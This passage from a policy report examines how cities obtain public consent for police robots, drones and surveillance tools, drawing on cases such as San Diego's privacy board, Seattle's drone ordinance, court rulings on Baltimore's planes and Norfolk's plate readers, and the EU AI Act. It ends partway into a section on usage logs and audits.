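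A more workable standard would require officials to seek out the most affected residents, answer their objections in public and report how the robot's use is spread across the city. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) use 22 documents about public technology in Oakland, Detroit and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show how officials can appear to meet this standard without meeting it. Allegheny said it had sought "input from the community" on software that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The people it consulted were mostly agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups and foundations, and no affected family appears as a participant in any of the documents.

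In 2020, a Detroit resident told the city council that police were using face recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilmember answered that crime victims wanted police to have every possible tool, and the council approved the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that records of such exchanges reduce an objection to a system's existence to one preference among many. They read official papers rather than interviewing officials, and their three cases, chosen to illustrate a theory, cannot show how common the pattern is. Still, the number of meetings a city held is poor evidence that residents agreed.

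### Votes, hearings, boards and polls

| Method | Before use? | Informed? | Specific? | Are the most affected heard? | Can it be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote | If the law requires it | Depends on what police disclose | Not if the robot is one item in a package | Through their representatives | Yes, by another vote |
| Public hearing | Often | Those who attend may be | If the proposal is | If they can attend | A hearing decides nothing |
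| Advisory board | If the law requires it | Usually the best informed | Yes, if it reviews each tool | Depends on who is appointed | It can only advise |
| Referendum | Usually | Depends on the campaign | Not if it covers several subjects | They vote, but can be outvoted | Usually needs another vote |
| Opinion poll | At any time | Often not | Depends on the wording | If the sample includes enough of them | A poll binds nobody |

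A council vote comes closest to meeting all five conditions, particularly when it follows a hearing and an advisory board's review.

Polls can reach people who never attend meetings, but the answers can depend on how the questions are worded. "Should police send a robot into a house where a gunman is hiding?" and "Should police use robots with cameras in your neighborhood?" could be about the same machine. A citywide poll can also include too few people from heavily policed neighborhoods. If such a neighborhood has 5 percent of a city's population, a random poll of 600 residents will include about 30 people from it, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Pusic and Garon write of public opposition to robot dogs, but they cite criticism from residents, politicians and civil liberties groups rather than a survey. People who are content with a police robot have little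 reason to speak up, so protests can't measure opinion across a city.

### The model ordinance

In 2016 the ACLU began its Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) campaign to persuade cities to pass surveillance ordinances like those Seattle and Oakland now have. The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) Model Bill* covers the funding, acquisition and deployment of police surveillance equipment, with optional additions on face recognition and military equipment. According to EFF, police must stop using a technology under the model if the council doesn't approve it. The council reviews its approvals every year and can change or withdraw them. Any emergency exception must be narrow, and residents can sue to enforce the rules.

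On paper, the ordinance meets every condition except agreement by the people most affected, but few places have adopted it. Pusic and Garon cited 23 jurisdictions in 2024, and the ACLU of Georgia now counts 26, with nearly 18 million people, or about 5 percent of Americans. New York City probably accounts for almost half of that population, and its council doesn't vote on police technology. Roughly 3 percent of Americans therefore live where a version of the ordinance gives elected officials a vote. Robots are better covered than most tools because California's military equipment law applies to them statewide, and California has more than a tenth of the US population.

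Places that pass surveillance ordinances don't always use them. *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here’s How They’re Doing* (Fidler, 2020) found active oversight in 50 to 60 percent of those places, on average two and a half years after passage. Seven places were active and four, mostly smaller, were inactive. Two laws were too new to judge, and Fidler could not verify what had happened in Nashville. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis, all in California, had gone furthest, approving equipment or policies, demanding changes to policies and completing annual reports. Only three of the 14 places banned the nondisclosure agreements that vendors use to keep technology secret.

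*Surveillance report*, produced by the law firm Hogan Lovells with a New York privacy group, found better transparency where the laws worked but concluded that it was too early to judge many of them. ACLU of Massachusetts (2019) obtained documents that it says show ordinances stopping secret agreements between police and Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company. The ACLU campaigns for these laws, but its claim is plausible because a rule requiring public approval should prevent secret deals.

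These studies measure activity and disclosure, but not how often councils refuse. San Diego's 54 approvals out of 54 could mean that councils approve whatever police ask for, or that police avoid asking for things a council would reject, as Oakland police did when they dropped their request for lethal robots. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to count the proposals that police withdrew or changed before a vote as well as those that councils rejected.

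### Oakland's commission

Oakland has one of the strongest versions of the law. The city created a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents organized against a surveillance center at its port. Before approving a surveillance technology, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected.

Pandey and Saxena report that the commission has nine volunteers and no full-time staff to obtain information from city departments. Brian Hofer, then its chair, sued in 2021. According to a magazine article reposted by mesazona (2021), he alleged that police had refused to provide use policies for older equipment, had let federal officials see data without written requests and had produced no audits of their plate readers since 2018. These are a plaintiff's claims, but Hofer was responsible for requesting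 the documents as chair.

The council can also overrule the commission. Police needed a new policy for Flock cameras before they could add private camera feeds to the system, but in 2025 the commissioners voted 4–2 against it, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. That December the council voted 7–1 for a $2.25 million contract covering nearly 300 cameras. Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) reported that eight months later the city still had not signed it.

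### San Diego's board

San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022 because of the controversy over police use of streetlight cameras, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). The law created a nine-member Privacy Advisory Board. The board had fully reviewed none of the city's 300 technologies when the council extended the deadline to September 2026, StateScoop reported. By early 2024, only the police network of cameras and plate readers had completed the process, which took eight months, according to The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024).

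The council then narrowed the law by exempting security cameras at public facilities, a police database whose information federal border officers can also see, and city staff on federal task forces, according to Courthouse News. The mayor's office also wanted to cut the board's review period from 90 days to 60, but the council kept it at 90 after board members called the change unworkable, according to KPBS (2024).

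KPBS's *San Diego’s surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024) reported that San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board could not meet in July 2024 because too many of its seats were vacant. A former member accused the mayor's administration of delaying appointments to avoid scrutiny. Two years later the board had a quorum again and 24 technologies left to review, according to its *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). The exemptions may explain part of the drop from 300.

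The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's advice on plate readers had little immediate effect. In its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the board found that Flock and the police were not complying with the ordinance, and urged the council to suspend use of the readers until the police revised their annual report on them. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's proposals, and the council renewed its approval 5–3, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). The police also signed a contract for another Flock product, Flock Nova, without telling the board. The board's chair then asked for a role in deciding which tools count as surveillance, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026).

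On November 16, 2026, the council voted 7–0 to withdraw its approval of the plate readers, five months after a majority had voted to keep the contract. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026) reports that one council member had already changed sides over fears of immigration enforcement. Another did so after news that police had allegedly used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The mayor, who had said in October that limiting the readers would make life easier for criminals, promised not to veto the decision. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that the council also voted 5–2 to withdraw approval of the streetlight cameras.

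The annual review made this possible. Without it, opponents would have had to wait for the contract to expire or persuade someone to put the subject on the agenda. But the board had warned the council a year earlier, and enough members changed their votes only after a scandal. A robot that police use a few times a year may never cause a scandal that reaches the news, even if its uses slowly widen.

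### San Francisco's voters loosen the rules

Asking the public doesn't always produce tighter limits. In 2019, San Francisco passed a law that made it the first city in the country to ban government use of face recognition and gave the Board of Supervisors control over police surveillance technology. In March 2024, voters passed Proposition E, which allowed police to use drones and to use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before the supervisors had to approve a policy for it. *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) places this change in the context of the growth of intelligence gathering after the September 11 attacks.

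The vote was binding, public and open to the whole electorate, and it shows that critics can't assume residents would refuse if asked. But voters had one yes-or-no choice on a package that included vehicle chases as well as surveillance, and it gave police a year's use of technologies that nobody had yet named. That is closer to open-ended permission than to consent to a specific robot. Police could now start using a new kind of surveillance robot and ask for approval afterwards, when refusing would mean taking away something they already used. The separate state law on military equipment still requires a vote before they buy one.

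### Seattle's cancelled drones

Seattle's police bought two small Draganflyer drones in 2010 with $82,000 from the Department of Homeland Security, without telling the council or the public. An EFF lawsuit exposed the plan in 2012, according to VICE's *The Seattle Police Dept Said It Would Get Rid of Its Drones*. Police apologized, demonstrated the drones, and said they would use them for search and rescue and to view large crime scenes, serious accidents and disasters. A draft ordinance would have banned general surveillance and flights over open-air gatherings but allowed face recognition.

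HeraldNet's *Mayor ends Seattle police drone efforts* reports that residents attacked the proposal at a council meeting in February 2013 and that the mayor ended the program the next day. The state's ACLU branch objected partly because police had obtained the drones without any public discussion. The department could offer reasonable limits by then, but it sought permission three years late.

Seattle's mayor said the drones would go back to the vendor, but the police couldn't return them because, according to a spokesman, they were "gently used" and the return period had expired. The council had meanwhile passed its 2013 surveillance ordinance. One member explained in MyNorthwest's *Seattle Police still have drones but no plans to use them* (2013) that the council did not want to be surprised again by equipment it didn't know about. In 2014 the police gave both aircraft to the Los Angeles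 Police Department. One city's refusal does not bind another, so a robot that residents reject can be transferred to a city whose residents have not been consulted.

### Refusals in Minnesota

In July 2026 Minneapolis police proposed a free 75-day trial of Skydio first-responder drones, based at a fire station in the north of the city. Residents submitted 165 pages of written testimony, and the proposal failed on a 6–6 vote, according to sUAS News' *‘Eyes in the sky’* (2026). Nearly 50 people had signed up to speak at a committee hearing. *Minneapolis police drone debate draws packed crowds concerned about privacy* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes a north Minneapolis resident who objected to giving police such technology in "our already over-surveilled neighborhoods". People in the area where the drones would be based were heard before any trial began, which is rare in the record of police robots.

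Two months later, neighboring St. Paul declined to expand its police drone program. Its police had flown Skydio drones since 2023 and wanted a $200,000 federal grant to do more. MPR News' *St. Paul City Council pulls grant request for police drone expansion* (2026) reported that on September 9 the council withdrew the resolution seeking the money and said it would not support expansion until the police had answered its questions. Existing flights could continue. One opponent said the community had never asked for the original program either, and wanted a public debate about whether to keep it.

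Many of the protesters objected to Skydio because ICE and the Israeli military also use its drones. A policy limiting how local police use drones would not address that objection. Two weeks earlier, the city had announced that it would remove its two Flock cameras. The mayor and police chief said they shared residents' concerns about other jurisdictions accessing data during a federal immigration operation (Medina, 2026, *St. Paul mayor, police chief announce removal of Flock cameras*). Function creep with the cameras may have reduced support for the drones.

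### Does slow approval cost lives?

Police and their supporters argue that reviews delay tools that could save lives. Pofahl (2026) reported in *St. Paul City Council blocks expansion of police drone program* that, days before the council's decision, a police drone helped officers find and rescue a child struggling in a pond. The police released video of the rescue the day before the meeting. But the drone belonged to the existing program, which the council left in place, so the rescue supports having drones but not adding more.

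The harm from a delay depends on how long it lasts, how often police would have used the tool, and how often it would have saved a life. Suppose a review takes eight months, as San Diego's did. Los Angeles police used their robot dog about once every three months, so the delay would have prevented two or three uses. None of their eight recorded uses clearly saved a life, although some probably reduced the danger to officers. Chula Vista's drones fly about 230 times a month, so the same delay would have prevented more than 1,800 flights, one of which might have been like the flight that found the burning car. The argument is therefore weak for legged robots but serious for drones that answer emergency calls.

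Delay is a better argument for quick reviews than for none. San Diego's backlog arose partly because the city had left board seats empty and not produced a full list of its technologies, according to advocates, and the extended deadline let departments keep using existing tools while they waited. A council could give its board 90 days to review a technology and then be required to vote. A city like Chula Vista would then forgo only about 700 drone flights during the review. Chula Vista held public forums before starting its drone-as-first-responder program and was still the first American city to launch one.

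An emergency exception can cover rare cases that can't wait, but a loosely worded one can make the law ineffective. Pandey and Saxena report that Detroit's 2021 ordinance lets police define the emergency and lets the council approve the use in closed session. A narrower exception would name the kinds of danger that qualify, end when the danger does, and require a public report afterwards.

Skipping consent can also interrupt or delay a robot's use. New York's police lost their first Digidog in 2021 after a public backlash and went two years without one. Seattle's police owned their drones for three years without using them on any case.

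## Which legal limits have stopped new uses, and which were bypassed?

The best evidence that a legal limit works is a case in which it stopped police from adopting a new use they wanted, but such cases are scarce. The clearest comes from Germany, where a law prevented detectives hunting a gunman from getting motorway toll records. City bans on face recognition were less effective, because police in three American cities got results from agencies or camera owners outside their own departments. Judging limits by such cases understates their effect a little, since a police force that never asks for a new use leaves no record, while a bypass can make the news.

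### Bans on face recognition

San Francisco banned its departments from using face recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, restricted it in 2020. The software compares a face with a collection of photos and lists likely matches. A detective without the software can still get a name by asking an officer in another city to run the photo.

The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Austin officers had received results from at least 13 searches. One Austin officer replied "That's him!" to a set of photos, and the man in the pictures was later charged with aggravated assault.

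San Francisco's ordinance bars departments from using face recognition software and from obtaining information that comes from it. A police spokesman conceded that the five requests broke the rule, but the city imposed no penalty. Since the department disowned the requests, they look more like misuse than function creep.

The New Orleans City Council banned face recognition in December 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022, letting police ask analysts at a state intelligence center to search for suspects in violent crimes. Politico reported in 2023 that officers had made 19 requests in less than a year, and that two had failed because the crimes did not qualify. The limit stopped those two searches because someone outside the investigation checked each request against a list of permitted crimes.

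Meanwhile, New Orleans police were getting face recognition from another source, a private nonprofit called Project NOLA that runs a network of cameras around the city. Its software compared passersby's faces with a watch list and sent alerts to officers' phones. The Post reported in May 2025 that this had gone on for about two years and had contributed to dozens of arrests. The police chief had paused the alerts in April.

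The alerts were function creep because the 2022 rule let police look for a particular suspect, not scan everyone on a street, and the council had not voted for them. They also had real benefits. When ten men escaped from the city's jail that May, the network's cameras helped police catch one of them within hours. The council could have weighed such cases, but nobody asked it to.

A ban on fitting police robots with face recognition would not stop anyone from sending the robots' video to an agency that has the software. Los Angeles police promised not to fit their robot dog with face recognition, but that promise has the same gap. A tighter rule would also cover the footage.

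### Seattle's permission rule

Seattle's police have no drones. *Why police drones are flying in Seattle despite surveillance policy*, an October 2026 Seattle Times story in the Daily Chronicle, reports that they have no plans to get any, although departments across the state are adding them. In nearby Redmond, a police drone can reach any part of the city within 90 seconds. Sergeant Patrick Michaud, a Seattle police spokesman, said Seattle's police aren't getting drones because of the city's surveillance ordinance, since getting the council's permission takes months.

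Police departments rarely name a rule as the reason they lack a tool. However, the ordinance does not forbid drones, and the police have used its approval process for things they wanted more than drones. In 2024 the council approved their plan for street cameras and a real-time crime center, where staff watch and search feeds from several sources together. The spokesman may therefore mean that, after the public defeat of their first drone program in 2013, the police don't expect drones to be worth the months of work or the argument.

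The council wrote its original rule that year, after controversy over those drones and over cameras installed along the waterfront without notice. An ACLU official said the law "must have teeth", and The Stranger's *A Weak Drone Law* reported that the state's ACLU branch wanted the vote delayed until the bill made the city auditor responsible for checking all drone and surveillance use.

Drones still fly in Seattle. On the night of January 12, 2026, King County sheriff's deputies chased a stolen Subaru into West Seattle, where it crashed. A woman at a motel near the airport had told them that someone had assaulted her and taken her keys and phone. West Seattle Blog's *King County Sheriff's Office pursuit ends with crash at 16th/Elmgrove, search ensues* (2026) reports that deputies asked for the county's helicopter, which was out of service, and apparently called in a drone operator instead.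 Seattle officers helped seal off the area, but the sheriff's office ran the case and supplied the police dog and the drone.

The King County Sheriff's Office's *Air Support* lists bad weather, a shortage of helicopter crew, and searches for suspects inside buildings among the reasons for sending a drone.

The sheriff's drone flight that night didn't break Seattle's ordinance, because the ordinance binds city departments and the sheriff answers to the county. Few residents would have wanted deputies to stop searching at the city limits, but the city council had never approved the drone they flew over West Seattle. If Seattle's police began asking the sheriff for drones on their own cases, the arrangement would resemble Austin's borrowed face searches. California's military equipment law partly closes this gap by requiring police to get approval to use listed equipment jointly with another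 agency in their own territory.

### What a narrow permission looks like

Seattle's fire department is seeking permission for three drones. Its proposal is much more specific than most police policies because it would send the drones only to a defined set of incidents. The department's *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses* (2026) also mentions rarer emergencies such as marine fires, railway incidents and earthquakes. The department estimates that it would have used the drones 2,589 times in 2025, at about 2 percent of the incidents it attended.

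Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Surveillance Impact Report Executive Summary* (2026) sets out the limits:

- The camera points at the horizon until the drone reaches the scene, and only then turns downward.
- Nobody records the video, sound or thermal images.
- Only fire department staff can watch. The department may not share the live video with other city departments, or with state or federal agencies.
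- Each viewing link works for one employee and one incident, and expires when the incident closes.
- The department may not use the video for enforcement.

Under the proposal, police could not quietly turn these drones into police drones, because they could not watch the feed and there would be no recording to request later. The proposal is untested, though, and a future council could loosen it.

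Isaacs and colleagues recommend narrow permission for police robots. In policing, they see an advantage in legal definitions of technology going out of date, which people usually count as a defect. If a council approves only a robot it has described closely, police have to seek new approval for a machine with new abilities. Seattle's 2023 policy on remotely operated vehicles had the opposite effect when, three years later, staff decided that it covered a robot dog.

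Lipton and Hussain (2026) argue in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that the department's drone use has outpaced its written policy and escaped existing local and state oversight since regular flights began two years ago. They write for an organization that campaigns for tighter rules, and the city's voters did approve police drones in broad terms, but that vote does not excuse the department from following its own policy. Bultman (2026), in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, found vague and missing entries in the flight records while the city's Police Commission was working on a more permissive policy. If the commission adopts it, the rule will have come after the practice, as Denmark's DNA law did in 2005.

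### Deletion rules

New Hampshire requires police to delete each plate number a reader records within three minutes, unless it matches a vehicle they are looking for or leads to an arrest or a similar outcome. Police can still spot a stolen car as it drives past, but nobody can look up where most cars were days earlier.

There is no well-known case of New Hampshire police wanting old plate data and being unable to get it, so strictly speaking the rule has not been shown to stop a new use. But its effect is easy to predict. The Texas sergeant who searched a month of camera records for a woman who had ended a pregnancy would have found almost nothing in a system that kept plates for three minutes. So would a school district checking where families sleep. A deletion rule works even if an officer enters a false reason for a search or no supervisor reads the log.

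New Hampshire's rule that police delete plate reader data within three minutes cannot stop new uses that happen live. If police add the plates of immigration violators to their watch list, the camera will flag those cars well within three minutes. Deletion can also hinder investigations, since detectives sometimes learn only days later which car matters. New Hampshire accepted this drawback, but most states with plate reader laws allow much longer storage.

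Robots and drones usually have no such rule. Isaacs and colleagues suggest recording each deployment in full, because video can expose misuse and explain accidents. They also suggest deleting the footage after a set period unless it relates directly to an investigation.

### Warrant rules for drones

HeraldNet reported that by early 2013, lawmakers in at least 11 states were considering limits on drones. A decade later, Isaacs and colleagues counted 20 states with laws on police drones. Nearly all of these laws required a warrant in some form before police used a drone to collect evidence.

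These laws go further than the US Constitution. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed police to look into a backyard from a plane without a warrant. *Search*, a set of model rules from the Policing Project, the New York University group that Friedman founded, argues that drones have weakened the reasoning behind that decision because they fly lower than planes, can be quieter and cost far less. It proposes requiring a warrant for drone surveillance of private property except in urgent circumstances.

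Illinois law kept police from using drones in a way they wanted until the legislature voted to change it. The state's 2014 law barred most police drone flights without a warrant and did not let police watch parades from the air. In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park. No one can know whether drones would have saved anyone there, but the following year the legislature allowed them over parades and other public events, in the same law that restricted weapons and face recognition on police drones.

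Florida's 2013 law barred police from using drones to gather evidence without a warrant, except in emergencies and a few other cases. In 2021 the legislature added several more exceptions, including flights over crowds of 50 or more people, traffic management and collecting evidence at crime scenes. It expanded the permitted uses openly, but the exceptions now cover much of what a police department would want a drone for.

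Washington State has no law requiring warrants for drone surveillance. A 2013 bill would have required them, along with the deletion of images of people who were not targets, according to WFSU (2013). Newstalk 870's *WA Legislature Won't Restrict Drones?* reported that the bill never came to a vote. It would probably not have affected the sheriff's search in West Seattle, because warrant laws generally exempt urgent pursuits. The same exemption covers most first-responder flights, so a warrant rule does little to limit a drone program's daily calls and more to limit planned surveillance.

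Breaking a warrant rule may also carry no consequence. In Michigan, a township hired a drone operator to photograph a couple's property without a warrant for a zoning dispute. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the township could use the pictures even if taking them had been an illegal search, because courts exclude such evidence mainly to deter police in criminal cases. That reasoning would make it easier to expand drone use from crime-fighting to code enforcement.

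### Baltimore's planes and Norfolk's cameras

In 2020 Baltimore police used planes to photograph about 90 percent of the city once a second during daylight. Each person appeared as a dot. After a shooting or robbery, analysts could trace the dots to and from the scene, then use street cameras and plate readers to identify the people. Police kept the images for 45 days, or longer if they related to a case.

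A community group, Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, sued and lost, first before a trial judge and then before a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In June 2021 the full court reversed those decisions by 8 votes to 7. It held that the images let police reconstruct the whole of a person's movements, and that looking through them without a warrant was an unconstitutional search.

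Baltimore's flights had already stopped in October 2020, and the city had canceled the contract before the ruling. The program ended for political reasons, but the ruling kept police from searching the images they still held and made a revival much harder. The plaintiffs needed more than a year to win their case against a six-month pilot, so the city could have kept flying through most of the lawsuit if it had wanted to.

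The plate reader case in Norfolk, Virginia, began in October 2024 and falls under the same appeals court. Over four and a half months, Flock cameras photographed plaintiff Lee Schmidt's car 475 times and co-plaintiff Crystal Arrington's 325 times, according to WHRO (2026). That is about three and a half pictures a day for Schmidt, while Baltimore's planes took one a second.

In January 2026 the trial judge ruled for the city because the cameras do not capture the whole of anyone's movements, according to Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). The judge recognized that more cameras might change the outcome, writing that "at least in Norfolk, Virginia, the answer is: not today." Courthouse News' *Judge holds Norfolk's license plate reader use constitutional* reported that the city was pleased but said it was mindful of privacy.

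The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where Soyfer and Frommer (2026) filed *Opening Brief of Appellants* on April 13. EFF and the ACLU support them in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, argues that police can combine plate data with other records to infer people's identities and connections. The Baltimore precedent helps the plaintiffs, but the appeals judges will have to decide how many gaps a record of someone's movements can have and still count as a record of the whole of those movements.

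The Norfolk ruling does little to limit function creep because it depends on how densely the cameras cover the city, not on why an officer searched. Police could add one camera at a time without any single camera clearly exceeding the legal limit. Under the ruling's reasoning, checking a child's address is no more of a search than looking for a murderer's car.

According to the Policing Project's model rules, most ground robots are too conspicuous to follow anyone secretly, and most drones have too little battery life to do it for long. These technical limits may not last, so the model rules would have a state's attorney general, or a similar official, write and regularly update the procedures for tracking people with robots.

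### The Bridges ruling in Britain

Cardiff resident Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police after their cameras probably scanned his face twice, once while he was shopping before Christmas in 2017 and once at a protest in 2018. The system compared faces in the crowd with a watch list and almost immediately deleted those that did not match.

The English Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges in August 2020. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. Its assessment of the privacy risks was defective, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court accepted that the benefits of the two deployments were proportionate to the intrusion on him.

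The force could therefore fix the faults by writing better rules. It stopped, revised its policy and started again. Other forces expanded their use too, and live face recognition became routine even though Bridges had won. By 2024 British police were scanning millions of faces a year. The ruling still helped, because police now have to state who may be on a watch list and why they chose a location. Outsiders can compare later uses with the authorized purpose in those statements.

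### Purpose limitation in European police law

American courts mostly examine how police obtained information, while European law also restricts what they do with it afterwards. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies purpose limitation to the police, who must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes.

Under a broad exception in EU law, police may use data for a different law enforcement purpose if a law authorizes the new use and the use is necessary and proportionate. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a Bulgarian man who gave information as a victim and later became a defendant in the same investigation. The court held that prosecuting him was a different purpose from investigating the crime, but that prosecutors could use the data if they met those conditions. A new use thus counts as a change of purpose more readily under European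 law than under American law, but European law often permits the change.

A German case shows how easily officials can ignore a legal limit on how data is used. During the pandemic, restaurants used an app called Luca to record their guests so that health offices could trace infections, and federal law barred any other use of these records. After a man died in a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, police got the local health office to release the details of 21 guests and contacted them as possible witnesses. Prosecutors later apologized and admitted that there had been no legal basis for using the data.

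German law has kept police from using truck toll records in criminal investigations. Gantries above the motorways record passing trucks, and the toll law forbids anyone to share, use or seize those records for another purpose. From 2008 a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles from his cab, and badly wounded a woman. The head of the federal criminal police wanted access to toll data for such cases, but the law did not allow it. Investigators instead set up their own plate readers along several stretches of motorway, compared the plates that had passed around the time of each shooting, and arrested the driver in 2013.

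The toll law is the clearest case of a rule preventing a use that police wanted, and the use would have been a good one. The law led investigators to collect millions of other drivers' plates, and it probably delayed them while a dangerous man was on the road. It held partly because its wording did not require officials to judge whether catching a gunman was "compatible" with collecting tolls. A government that wants exceptions can ask parliament for them, as Danish detectives should have done for their DNA database.

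### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds bans on particular police uses of AI. Two of these bans are relevant to police robots, and both have applied since February 2025.

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition, or other live biometric identification from a distance, in public places. It allows three exceptions: searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; and finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In urgent cases police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused,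 they must stop and delete the results. These rules would apply to a patrol robot with live face recognition just as they do to a fixed camera.

The EU also bars police from using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but software may support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts connected to a crime. Pasco County's scores drew on police records, including reports that listed a person only as a victim, so a European court would have to decide whether they were based solely on profiling. Forecasts about places, such as PredPol's, generally fall outside the ban.

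The main gap in the EU AI Act's ban on live facial recognition is recorded video. The Act classifies searching recorded video for a face as "high-risk" rather than banning it, so police need authorization for many searches and suppliers must meet technical requirements. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027. To discourage police from avoiding the ban by briefly delaying a search, the Act counts searches made after a short delay as live, but it does not say how many minutes a short delay can last.

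Hungary came close to testing the AI Act. In March 2025 its parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and extended police face recognition to petty offenses, which included attending a banned march. Legal scholars and activists argued that this violated the Act. More than 100,000 people marched that June, and police announced afterwards that they would not penalize participants. The size of the crowd explains that decision at least as well as the Act does. So far there is no well-documented case in which the Act stopped a police force.

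### Three questions for a robot in a home

Most of these limits concern data. Police already have rules for entering a house, written for human officers, and legislators could extend them to robots. Isaacs and colleagues think this would often help, but warn against copying every rule. Rules that constrain officers, such as the need for a warrant, usually guard against the same harm when a machine does the searching. Other rules give officers extra powers because the job is dangerous, but a robot's operator may be in no danger. Isaacs and colleagues propose three questions, applied below to a home search.

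1. *Should a robot do this at all?* Perhaps only when there is a particular advantage, for instance if the suspect may have set traps. Policing Project's model rules would let police use a robot to carry out a search warrant only for specific reasons, which officers would record beforehand. Saying them aloud to a body camera would be enough.
2. *Does the robot need the same freedom as an officer?* After an arrest in a home, officers may make a quick sweep for other people who might attack them. With a robot, that reason is much weaker. But someone else in the house could be in danger too, so Isaacs and colleagues suggest allowing the sweep only when police have reason to believe others are present.
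3. *Would the harm behind the existing rule still occur?* A search without a warrant invades a home whether a person or a machine carries it out, so the warrant rule should apply in full. The duty to tell arrested people their rights should also apply, because a robot can be as intimidating as an officer.

When Los Angeles police used their robot dog to search a house under a warrant in September 2024, after a police shooting, they could easily have given a specific reason for using it. If officers recorded a reason each time, the city council could see whether the reasons were getting weaker. Weaker reasons could stretch "barricaded suspects" to cover any building with a locked door.

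Applying the same rules to robots and officers is a limited safeguard. Police can get a warrant for most crimes, so requiring one does not confine a robot to the emergencies for which a city bought it. Rules written for officers also don't account for the equipment attached to robots. A laser scanner can produce a 3D model of a bedroom that police can revisit for years, whereas an officer who walks through remembers only some of it. Isaacs and colleagues would therefore also require a warrant in some cases when a robot outside a home uses thermal cameras or sensors that detect drugs or explosives.

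| Limit | Test case | Result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on face recognition | San Francisco and Austin | Officers got searches from other agencies | No penalty in San Francisco |
| Face recognition for listed crimes only | New Orleans, 2022–2025 | Two requests refused, but a private network sent live alerts | Outside camera owners |
| Council permission | Seattle's drones | Police have none; the sheriff's fly there | Binds only city departments |
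| Rapid deletion | New Hampshire's plate readers | No known attempt; old data does not exist | Live alerts still work |
| Warrant for drones | Illinois parades | No flights until the legislature allowed them | Exceptions for emergencies, and new ones over time |
| US constitutional ruling | Baltimore's planes | Searches of stored images ruled unlawful | Came after the flights ended |
| US constitutional ruling | Norfolk's plate readers | City won; appeal filed | Depends on camera coverage, not purpose |
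| British privacy ruling | Bridges | Police stopped, rewrote the rules and resumed | Better paperwork can satisfy it |
| Purpose limitation | Contact-tracing data in Mainz | Police got the data; prosecutors apologized | Officials have to refuse |
| Absolute bar on a second use | German toll data | Detectives did not get the data | Blocks good uses too |
| EU ban on live face recognition | Budapest Pride, 2025 | No use known to have been stopped | Recorded video |

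## Do audits, usage logs and company promises keep uses in bounds?

A limit on a police tool does little unless someone outside the unit that uses it can find out what the unit did. Auditors usually start with a usage log, the record that software or an operator keeps of each use. In the autumn of 2026, three reviews found problems with the oversight of Seattle's real-time crime center. One, by the city's Inspector General, found that staff could open a camera without recording a reason. Companies also promise to restrict what customers do with their products, but those promises cover little, as Boston Dynamics' sale of robot dogs to ICE in September 2026 shows.

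### What a log has to record

Five facts about each use are enough to reveal a change of purpose, if officers record them honestly.

| Fact | What it can reveal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the tool | Spread to new units or agencies | Several people share an account |
| When | Growth, or use at odd hours | A total can't show what the uses were for |
| Why | Uses outside the authorized purpose | Officers type "investigation" |
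| Which case | Whether the stated reason is true | Officers reuse a valid number |
| Who received the data | Spread to new recipients | Copies made outside the software leave no entry |

Suppose a council approves a robot for standoffs, and police use it 20 times a year. In the first year, 18 uses are standoffs and two are routine building searches. In the third year, eight are standoffs and 12 are searches. The yearly total is the same, but a log that gives the reason for each use would show that searches had grown from 10 percent of uses to 60 percent. If officers entered "SWAT operation" as the reason every time, the log would not show this change.

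Officers often write vague log entries even when they have nothing to hide, because such entries are quick to type and they rarely face consequences for them. Vague entries have made a large share of plate reader searches impossible to classify. A menu of permitted purposes would work better than a blank text box, especially if choosing "other" sent the entry to a supervisor.

The case number matters most to an auditor because it leads to records that the officer may not have written, such as a dispatcher's notes on a 911 call. Without it, the auditor has only the officer's own account. With case numbers, an auditor can pick 50 uses at random, open the case files and count how many fit the approved purpose.

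New York police log the dates, places and purposes of their tactical robots' deployments, but those facts alone would not reveal that officers had begun using a new sensor. A robot's log also needs to record which attachments the robot carried and how much it did without an operator.

### Seattle's crime center and its reviewers

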